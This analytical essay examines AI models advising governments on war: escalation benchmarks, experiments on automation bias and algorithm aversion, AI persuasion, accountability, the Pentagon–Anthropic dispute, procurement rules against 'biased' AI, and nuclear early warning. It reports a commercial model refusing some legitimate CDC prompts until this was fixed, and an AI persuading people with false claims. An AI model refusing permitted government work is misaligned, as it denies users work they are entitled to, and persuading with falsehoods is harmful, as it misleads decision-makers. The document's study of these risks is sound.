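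The findings on countries are the hardest to interpret, partly because they seem to conflict. In the 2025 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that models tended to give the United States more escalatory advice than China or Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States had the lowest rate of nuclear answers, at 10 per cent, and North Korea had the highest, at 31 per cent. The two benchmarks used different models and scenarios, and the nuclear rate leaves out conventional force, which a country with a powerful army and navy may prefer. So neither result shows that language models in general favour or oppose a particular country.

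Advice that differs between countries isn't necessarily biased. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a closer review of a sample of the nuclear benchmark's answers, a quarter of those for China mentioned that promise. A model that ignored such policies would be a worse adviser. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the differences in their nuclear results a bias, because that would require a neutral standard to compare them against.

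An unjustified difference in how a model advises different countries could do the most harm when officials use the same model both to advise them and to play their opponent. If it recommends escalation more readily to the United States than to China in identical situations, American officials would get bold advice and a mild simulated Chinese response, and each would make the other look more sensible. Officials can check for this by swapping the two countries' names and seeing whether the advice changes. If it does, the model's explanation may cite China's promise, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Officials can test the explanation by telling the model that China has abandoned the promise and asking again. If the advice stays the same, the promise probably wasn't the reason.

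## How officials respond to machine advice

Officials will run such checks only if they doubt the advice. They can doubt it too little, which is called automation bias, or so much that they reject machine output that is better than their own estimates, which is called algorithm aversion. Justified reliance means trusting a system as far as its record and the available evidence support, which will sometimes lead an official to follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

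People have died both when military crews rejected correct machine output and when they relied on faulty output. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes those accidents partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an organisation that used the automatic settings by habit.

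A bad outcome doesn't prove either bias, though. Suppose software identifies aircraft correctly 98 times in 100 and a crew working alone does so 90 times. A crew that always follows the software will make two mistakes instead of ten, but both will look like automation bias at an inquiry. Researchers therefore need experiments in which they control whether the advice is right and know what the person could have seen.

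### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and randomly made its advice right or wrong.

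Participants switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the rate was 20 per cent among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those with more knowledge are better balanced.

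However, switching doesn't necessarily show bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who can't do a task has good reason to accept advice from a system that has reportedly passed extensive tests. The advice was worthless because it was wrong about half the time, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the first study. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful viewer could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The real gap may be wider, because wrong advice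 can mislead only people who started with the right answer. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the comparison group 52 per cent. If those scores held, about one in nine cadets who had been right gave up their answer, compared with about one in three in the comparison group.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure looks too high, because the cadets' 516 trials roughly match *all* the easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524), including those in which the advice matched their own answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the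 AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about how people reject good advice, although its evidence about following bad advice is good.

### Officers, air strikes and crises

Experiments on the use of force have found more distrust. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers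 found no automation bias.

These results are hard to reconcile with anonymous testimony that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender marked. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of hasty approval were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected error rates commanders had decided to accept. But the experimental results and the testimony could both be true. A participant in an experiment judges a few strikes and knows that researchers are watching, while an officer at war may have a hundred to review and orders to keep going.

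A rival's use of AI can affect decisions too. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) examined whether AI changes military decision-making. The Cato Institute's summary of a talk by Lin-Greenberg describes survey experiments on American national security practitioners, in which AI use by either side had a statistically significant, though not necessarily large, effect on decisions in a crisis. The summary concludes that AI can alter how decision-makers see a rival, so officials may have to assess the rival's AI as well as their own.

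*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which varied the features of hypothetical AI systems to see which affected trust. Officers trusted AI more in strategic deliberations if it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, remained under some human control or was overseen by international bodies. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The survey shows what senior officers think they should trust, but an officer who asks for human control in a questionnaire may still approve a machine's list without checking it when tired.

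People may also be less careful when AI only advises than when it is in charge. Virginia Commonwealth University describes two large simulations in which Christopher Whyte, who works there, put military and policy professionals through a crisis. When AI was in charge, participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence, but when it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI. This is a concern because an aid can settle much of a decision by choosing the options.

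### When a team does worse than its better member

Governments often hope that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for 420 papers on generative AI. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

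| Human–AI team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average team in the newer experiments would beat about 70 per cent of people working alone. It would still score about a third of a standard deviation below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In the 2024 analysis, teams gained when people outperformed the AI and lost when the AI outperformed people. This fits the earlier finding that overrides help only when the official can pick the right cases.

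The second row for 2026 rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The more serious problem for a cabinet is that nobody can tell whether people or the AI perform better until someone has checked their answers. A ministry can check answers about ship recognition, and should then consider letting the software count ships on its own. It has no such check for decisions to run a blockade, so these results don't show that a prime minister who overrules the software makes the decision worse.

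Teams also tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, but it supports dividing the work instead of having everyone comment on everything.

### A machine's paper before the council

Suppose the island ally's national security council meets on the seventh day of the eleven, the last day a convoy could sail in time. The members have 40 minutes and a paper written by a language model. It recommends that the convoy sail tonight and puts the chance of shooting at 20 per cent.

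Nobody in the room has time to read the intercepts, so the members depend on the paper. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched their answers more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. The increase was about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4 points after human advice, so pressure seems to make people rely more on any adviser, human or machine. A machine can also add to the time pressure by giving more advice. In a wargame about Taiwan described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI council made recommendations on nearly every angle of the crisis, while the human council concentrated on what it thought most pressing. If the paper has 30 recommendations and the members have 40 minutes, they can spend 80 seconds on each.

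The 20 per cent is also the first number anyone hears. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 per cent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. Psychologists call this anchoring. A defence minister who would have put the chance of shooting at 50 per cent may say 30 after hearing 20. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and most kept it. Council members who read the paper first haven't formed their own answer, so those experiments may understate a machine's influence on them.

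*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which online participants rated a British policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give part of a one-pound bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

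The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An admiral with three minutes to speak would not have time to answer 37 claims, even if half of them were wrong.

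However, the researchers had told their AI to persuade, which a model that summarises options is not told to do. There was also no rival adviser to contradict the AI, while a council has members who disagree. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but the council has to decide within the hour, before the effect would fade.

The foreign minister asks why the chance is only 20 per cent, and the model gives four reasons. The evidence is mixed on whether such explanations help. *AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, and *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But in a 2021 study of text classification and logic questions, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or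 wrong. An explanation helps if it names something the minister can check, such as an intercepted order, but plausible claims about the rival's interests may only make her more comfortable with the number.

A navy planner who has relied on software for two years may no longer be able to tell the prime minister whether a timetable is realistic. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that Polish doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the procedures they did without it, though other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. Reliable software can also weaken the habit of checking. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

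A machine's recommendation could make it harder for officials to object in a meeting, because a doubter has to oppose both the group and what looks like a neutral analysis. Opposing the group is already hard. In 1961 the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then an aide to President Kennedy, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings that approved it. The psychologist Irving Janis later used the invasion as a leading example of groupthink, in which the wish for agreement stops a group from examining its plan. Lushenko notes that people sometimes base their trust in AI on how others treat it. If a prime minister opens a meeting by praising the machine's recommendation, the other ministers may accept it without any of them having judged it.

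### Whether the person in the loop judges independently

Defenders of current policy can answer that a person still decides and so provides a second judgement, but whether that is true depends on how the person reaches it. Suppose the software mistakes a naval exercise for an invasion in 10 cases out of 100, and a minister reading the raw reports would make the same mistake in 20. If their errors are unrelated and the government acts only when both identify an invasion, it will act wrongly in 2 cases. But if the minister adopts the software's reading in half the cases where it is wrong, and judges the rest for herself, the government will act wrongly in 6, because her review will catch only 4 of the software's 10 errors instead of 8.

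Kahn and colleagues' experiment gave participants nearly ideal conditions for independent judgement. They committed to an answer first, could see the evidence and had a rule for interpreting it, but some still gave up correct answers. A council member has none of these three advantages when she reads a machine's summary of intercepts she has never seen.

The Australian Army Research Centre put participants through realistic battlefield simulations and concluded that people may sometimes ignore an AI aid's output. Doing so preserves their independence but wastes the advice. A human in the loop may therefore judge independently, copy the machine's judgement, or refuse to look at it.

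### Training, stubborn leaders and the limits of the samples

Training might correct these faults, and the cadets are the best evidence for it. They followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, a distinction the public hardly made. But training may not explain these differences, because nobody assigned it at random. West Point selects its students, and the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the public, when AI was much more familiar. Training also works best when people soon find out whether they were right, which ministers, unlike aircraft spotters, seldom do.

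A second reply is that machines will have little power over leaders, who often ignore advice of any kind. In 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack, and in 1965 President Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam against the written advice of his under-secretary of state, George Ball. These cases are good reason to doubt that a determined leader would obey a computer. But leaders who reject unwelcome advice often accept advice that suits them. A prime minister who already wants to sail can cite the paper's 20 per cent and ignore its list of risks. The machine wouldn't have changed her mind, but it could make her decision look better supported and harder for colleagues to oppose.

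It is uncertain how far these results apply to senior officials. Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that the public could stand in for the people who would identify aircraft in practice, because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ. They later found a large difference when they studied cadets. Cadets in their early twenties are also an imperfect stand-in for ministers, and none of the experiments tested a real cabinet in a real crisis.

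The evidence suggests that senior officials would be harder to sway than online volunteers. In the aircraft task, people with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. Senior officials are usually confident. Knowledge also gives some protection against persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The British officials in the CETaS exercise also questioned AI intelligence more closely than ordinary intelligence.

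But a minister can discount a machine's advice only if she knows it came from a machine. The Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human officer. If a junior analyst accepts a model's assessment and signs it, the minister will probably trust it as much as she trusts the analyst. The people who first decide whether to believe the machine may therefore be more like the cadets in these experiments than like the minister.

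## Responsibility for decisions, and who shapes the advice

Suppose a minister acts on an assessment that a model wrote and a junior analyst signed, and the assessment turns out to be wrong. It isn't obvious who should answer for the decision. Some people think this is a reason to limit machine authority however accurate machines become. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision to go to war needs someone who can answer for it.
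2. A machine can't answer for anything.
3. A person who follows advice she couldn't assess can answer for the decision only in part.
4. So machines should have only limited authority over decisions to go to war.

Answering for a decision means explaining it to people who have a right to ask, and bearing the consequences if the explanation is poor. Leaders who expect to do this have a reason to be careful, and somebody owes the families of the dead an explanation. Someone should therefore have to answer for these decisions, but that doesn't require a person to make each one. When a missile-defence battery fires automatically, nobody decides on each launch, but the officers who set its rules can answer for those rules.

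The second premise is also true, at least for now. A model can't reliably explain what produced its output, and it has no office to lose. Its developer can answer for some things, by paying damages or losing a contract. But the premise doesn't settle which people should answer when a model's advice is wrong.

The third premise is the weakest, because leaders have always relied on advice they couldn't check. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated the defector Curveball's invented story about Iraqi laboratories to the UN Security Council. Powell couldn't test the story himself, but people still held him responsible for the speech, and he later called it a blot on his record. A leader who relies on advice has to answer for what she knew about the source, how much she staked on it, and whether she looked for a second opinion.

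Defenders of the argument can reply that a human adviser can answer for the advice, in addition to the person who acts on it. A presidential commission could ask the analysts behind the Iraq estimate why they had believed Curveball. If a model writes the estimate, nobody can give that explanation unless an analyst has checked the work and adopted it as her own.

This reply is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that the argument from responsibility limits machine authority most where nobody can show that relying on the machine was justified. An admiral who relies on ship-counting software with a measured error rate can explain exactly why that was reasonable, but a prime minister who goes to war on a forecast never tested on similar cases can't give such an explanation.

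### Blaming the machine and blaming the person who signed

In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Toni Erskine draws on a research project funded by the Australian government to identify two ways AI advice could make war more likely. She calls the first "misplaced responsibility". Leaders may come to feel that a system has taken over part of the burden of deciding, although it can't be a responsible agent. If going to war feels less like their own act, they may do it more readily.

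Her second risk, "predicted permissibility", is that a system's output makes a difficult legal and moral question look settled. A state that claims self-defence must show that force was necessary and proportionate. If a model estimated an 85 per cent chance of an enemy attack, a cabinet could easily treat that figure as permission to use force, even though it doesn't show that diplomacy had failed or that a smaller response wouldn't have been enough.

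The experiments give Erskine's first worry only mixed support, because the Israeli personnel were warier of strikes based on a system's information and Whyte's professionals hesitated when AI was in charge. But these results don't show whether participants felt less responsible, and nobody has run such a test on a real cabinet.

Erskine recommends that governments state explicitly that responsibility for war stays with political and military leaders and the relevant legislature. She also wants designers to avoid making systems seem human and to build in reminders of their limits. These measures take little effort and are probably worth adopting. However, an organisation can use the principle that people remain responsible to put all the blame on whoever last approved the machine's output.

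The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Federal investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's supervision of its drivers, and found that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

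The driver deserved some of the blame, and an officer who approves a bad target might too. But if that officer had 80 targets to review in two hours, the commander who set the deadline had more control over the result. So did whoever decided that a target would go forward unless somebody objected. An inquiry should ask what each person knew and could have changed, which may mean examining people who weren't present when the target was approved.

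### Legal, moral and democratic responsibility

Legal responsibility for starting a war falls first on the state. In a brief for Erskine's project, the law professor Ashley Deeks considers errors caused by developers training a system badly, an enemy corrupting its data, or two states' systems interacting unexpectedly. If such an error leads a state to use force, she thinks the state has probably broken international law, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse, though she adds that this area of law is still undeveloped. On her account, if the island's ally bombed the blockading fleet because software had mistaken an exercise for an invasion, the legality of the attack would depend largely on how carefully the ally had tested and protected that software.

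Moral responsibility belongs to individuals and depends on what they knew or should have known. An official who bought an untested system because it was cheap can be responsible for its consequences years later.

Democratic responsibility doesn't require personal fault. Before the October 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence told Prime Minister Golda Meir that an Egyptian and Syrian attack was unlikely. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, called for removing the head of military intelligence and the army's chief of staff but didn't blame Meir. She still resigned within days of its first report, because much of the public had lost confidence in her government. A prime minister misled by a computer could leave office in the same way, so machine advice weakens democratic responsibility less than it weakens the other two kinds.

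Voters and legislators still need to find out what happened. In some respects a model is easier to examine than a human adviser. If officials have kept the exact version, the prompt and the documents they supplied, a parliamentary committee can ask for a rerun. The outcome of the crisis won't affect the saved model's answer, whereas a human adviser who knows the outcome may remember his advice as better than it was. If the cabinet saw a paper that recommended sailing, but only 30 of 100 reruns recommend it, the committee would have good reason to ask whether officials had chosen that paper from several. The committee could also change one fact at a time to see what the advice depended on.

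These tests would show what influenced the recommendation, but they can't show why the government thought the aim was worth a war. Bianca Baggiarini, another contributor to Erskine's project, warns against pursuing technical transparency at the expense of social and political transparency. A committee would make that mistake if it spent a month on a model's settings and never got the prime minister to explain her aims.

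A legislature also needs access to the companies, since they know how they trained the model. Such access has become harder to get in the United States. On 20 November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the contracting agency considers privileged. The order could let the executive branch decide how much Congress learns from an AI developer about advice the government received.

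### How developers shape what a state is told

A developer influences advice before an official asks for it, by choosing the training text, the kinds of answer to reward and the requests the model should refuse. Sarah Logan, writing for Erskine's project, points out that intelligence agencies can't easily build large language models themselves, because commercial firms control most of the data, and can't easily inspect the data behind the models they buy. She adds that much of this data is English-language text from the internet. Ministries that buy a model therefore get dispositions they didn't choose, including how readily it recommends force, which has been measured and differs between models.

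A lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude has produced the clearest public account of how this works for a government model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic controls the commercial version by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requiring users to accept a usage policy. The Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. There, the monitoring can't intervene and Anthropic can't see its results. The usage policy is only a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

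Once Claude Gov is installed, Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before approving. Training is therefore the most important influence on advice and the hardest to inspect. Officials notice a refusal at once. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude was refusing some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Officials are much less likely to notice that a model tends to put the cautious option first.

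### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

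That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the supply chain label is meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, while forcing Anthropic to supply Claude implies that the company is essential to national security.

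Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He formalised the designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Meanwhile American forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran.

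Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each law, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: declined to suspend the designation |
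| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and was arguing instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin also held that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary committing sabotage.

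The majority in Washington read the other law more broadly. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, that law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the judges held that training restrictions into a model counts. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them saying the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted, and attributed the ban to the contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

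Lin stressed that the two prohibitions were terms in a contract, while the majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic also trains Claude not to do certain tasks. Training is the greater concern for a government that wants advice, because a contract term doesn't change the model's answers. But every developer trains its models to avoid some tasks, so the majority's reading could apply to any company that sells a language model to the Pentagon.

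On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of late November 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

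### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael has said that the company wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of the prohibitions, which would be a serious handicap in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a more modest case for the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

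Anthropic replies that it accepts the military's right to make military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei saying that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He argues that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

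Amodei's two prohibitions have different kinds of justification. The one on weapons raises a largely factual question, whether Claude can control them safely. Anthropic has useful evidence on this, and the Pentagon can run its own tests. But a company has no special authority on how far a state may watch its citizens, because that is a question of values, and the Pentagon is right that elected institutions should decide it.

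But "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision with the executive, because few laws deal specifically with military AI and the Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. Its spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Congress could ban both with little effect on the Pentagon's plans. "All lawful uses" would then exclude both uses, and no company would need to insist on the prohibitions itself.

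Until Congress acts, a company may reasonably refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and the government may reasonably buy elsewhere. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. A company's refusal matters more when the government has no alternative, and in March CBS News reported that Claude was the only large AI model operating on the Pentagon's classified systems.

Neither prohibition deals directly with advice on whether to fight. CBS News reports that Anthropic's government policy also required that people make any decisions on military targets, and that OpenAI described its Pentagon agreement as ruling out "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI's clause comes closer to covering advice on going to war. But a prime minister who signs whatever the model recommends has technically made the decision herself, so the clause might not apply to her.

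### "Unbiased AI" and models that agree with their owners

The Pentagon now also sets terms for the answers it gets from language models. On 20 October 2026 its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued guidance on putting the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for these models. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the principle of "truth-seeking" means that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that it should not manipulate its answers to favour an ideological position.

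A contractor has 15 business days to respond when officials notify it of an output that seems to break these principles. The Pentagon treats compliance as a material part of the contract, so a company that won't make a required correction could lose the Pentagon's business. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* notes that the White House memo behind the guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. It is unclear how the Pentagon will treat the systems that matter most for decisions on war.

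Parts of the guidance would improve advice. Analysts benefit when a model's answers indicate uncertainty, and when they know about extra instructions or filters that a reseller has added, which contractors may have to disclose. But it is hard to decide what counts as ideological. If a model advises that a proposed strike would violate international law, one official may consider this a legal judgement and another may report it as bias. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the language is broad and that officials could apply it unevenly.

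Complaints can bias a model even if every one of them is justified. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 assessments of a rival, of which 10 overstate the danger and 10 understate it. Officials who expect a war report 8 of the understatements but only 1 of the overstatements, because the other overstatements seem right to them. The developer corrects all nine reported errors. The model now makes only 11 errors, but 9 of them overstate the danger. Its assessments have become more accurate on average and also more likely to match what officials already believe.

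Companies have a commercial reason to go along with this, and it has been stronger since June, when a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its AI policies. There seems to be no public evidence that a government has tuned a model to share its views. The closest case concerns refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a freedom-of-information lawsuit revealed the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A model that rarely refuses can still describe a plan as reckless, and a planning staff has good reasons to want one that will discuss weapons. But if officials also complain whenever the model criticises their plans, the developer may train it to stop criticising them too. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having reviewers check a random sample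 of outputs, including those that nobody complained about.

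## Decisions to use nuclear weapons

The Pentagon has fought to stop suppliers from limiting how it uses AI, but American commanders accept that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The governments of Britain, France, China and India say the same. No other limit on AI's authority has such wide support. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, and a nuclear exchange could kill millions of people within an hour. An AI system also has no real cases to learn from, because nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Leaders warned of an attack may have only minutes to respond.

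The lack of time could be a reason for or against automation, since it is also why armed forces automate missile defence. In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that warning times were becoming so short that the United States should consider an automated nuclear response based on AI. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a similar idea that Soviet planners discussed in the 1980s. A reserve command post would have ordered a launch automatically once it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The idea didn't win enough support among Soviet leaders, and the system never operated in that mode.

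A country can also give its leaders more time to decide by building forces that can survive an attack. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government with such forces can wait until it knows whether a reported attack is real.

### From the sensor to the order

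A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15 minutes. In that time, an American warning has to pass through several stages, and AI could contribute to each of them without ordering a launch.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellites detect the heat of a rocket, and radars later track it | Distinguish missiles from sunlight, fires and space launches |
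| Warning | Officers judge whether the detection is real | Compare the sensors and estimate the probability of an attack |
| Conference | Commanders brief the president, usually from a distance | Summarise the evidence and predict the enemy's next move |
| Options | Advisers present strike plans prepared in advance | Rank the plans or draft new ones, with estimates of casualties and retaliation |
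| Order | The president chooses, proves his identity with a code, and crews carry out the order | Check that the order is genuine and route it to the forces |

A president could therefore make every final decision and still retaliate against an attack that software had falsely detected. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, named early warning as an area AI is entering and said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

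### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case of a person having to judge a computer's warning of nuclear attack occurred on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty shortly after midnight when a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and changed its message to "missile strike". Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

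Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture didn't confirm a launch. He called headquarters and reported a false alarm. Twenty-three minutes later no missile had landed, and he knew he had been right.

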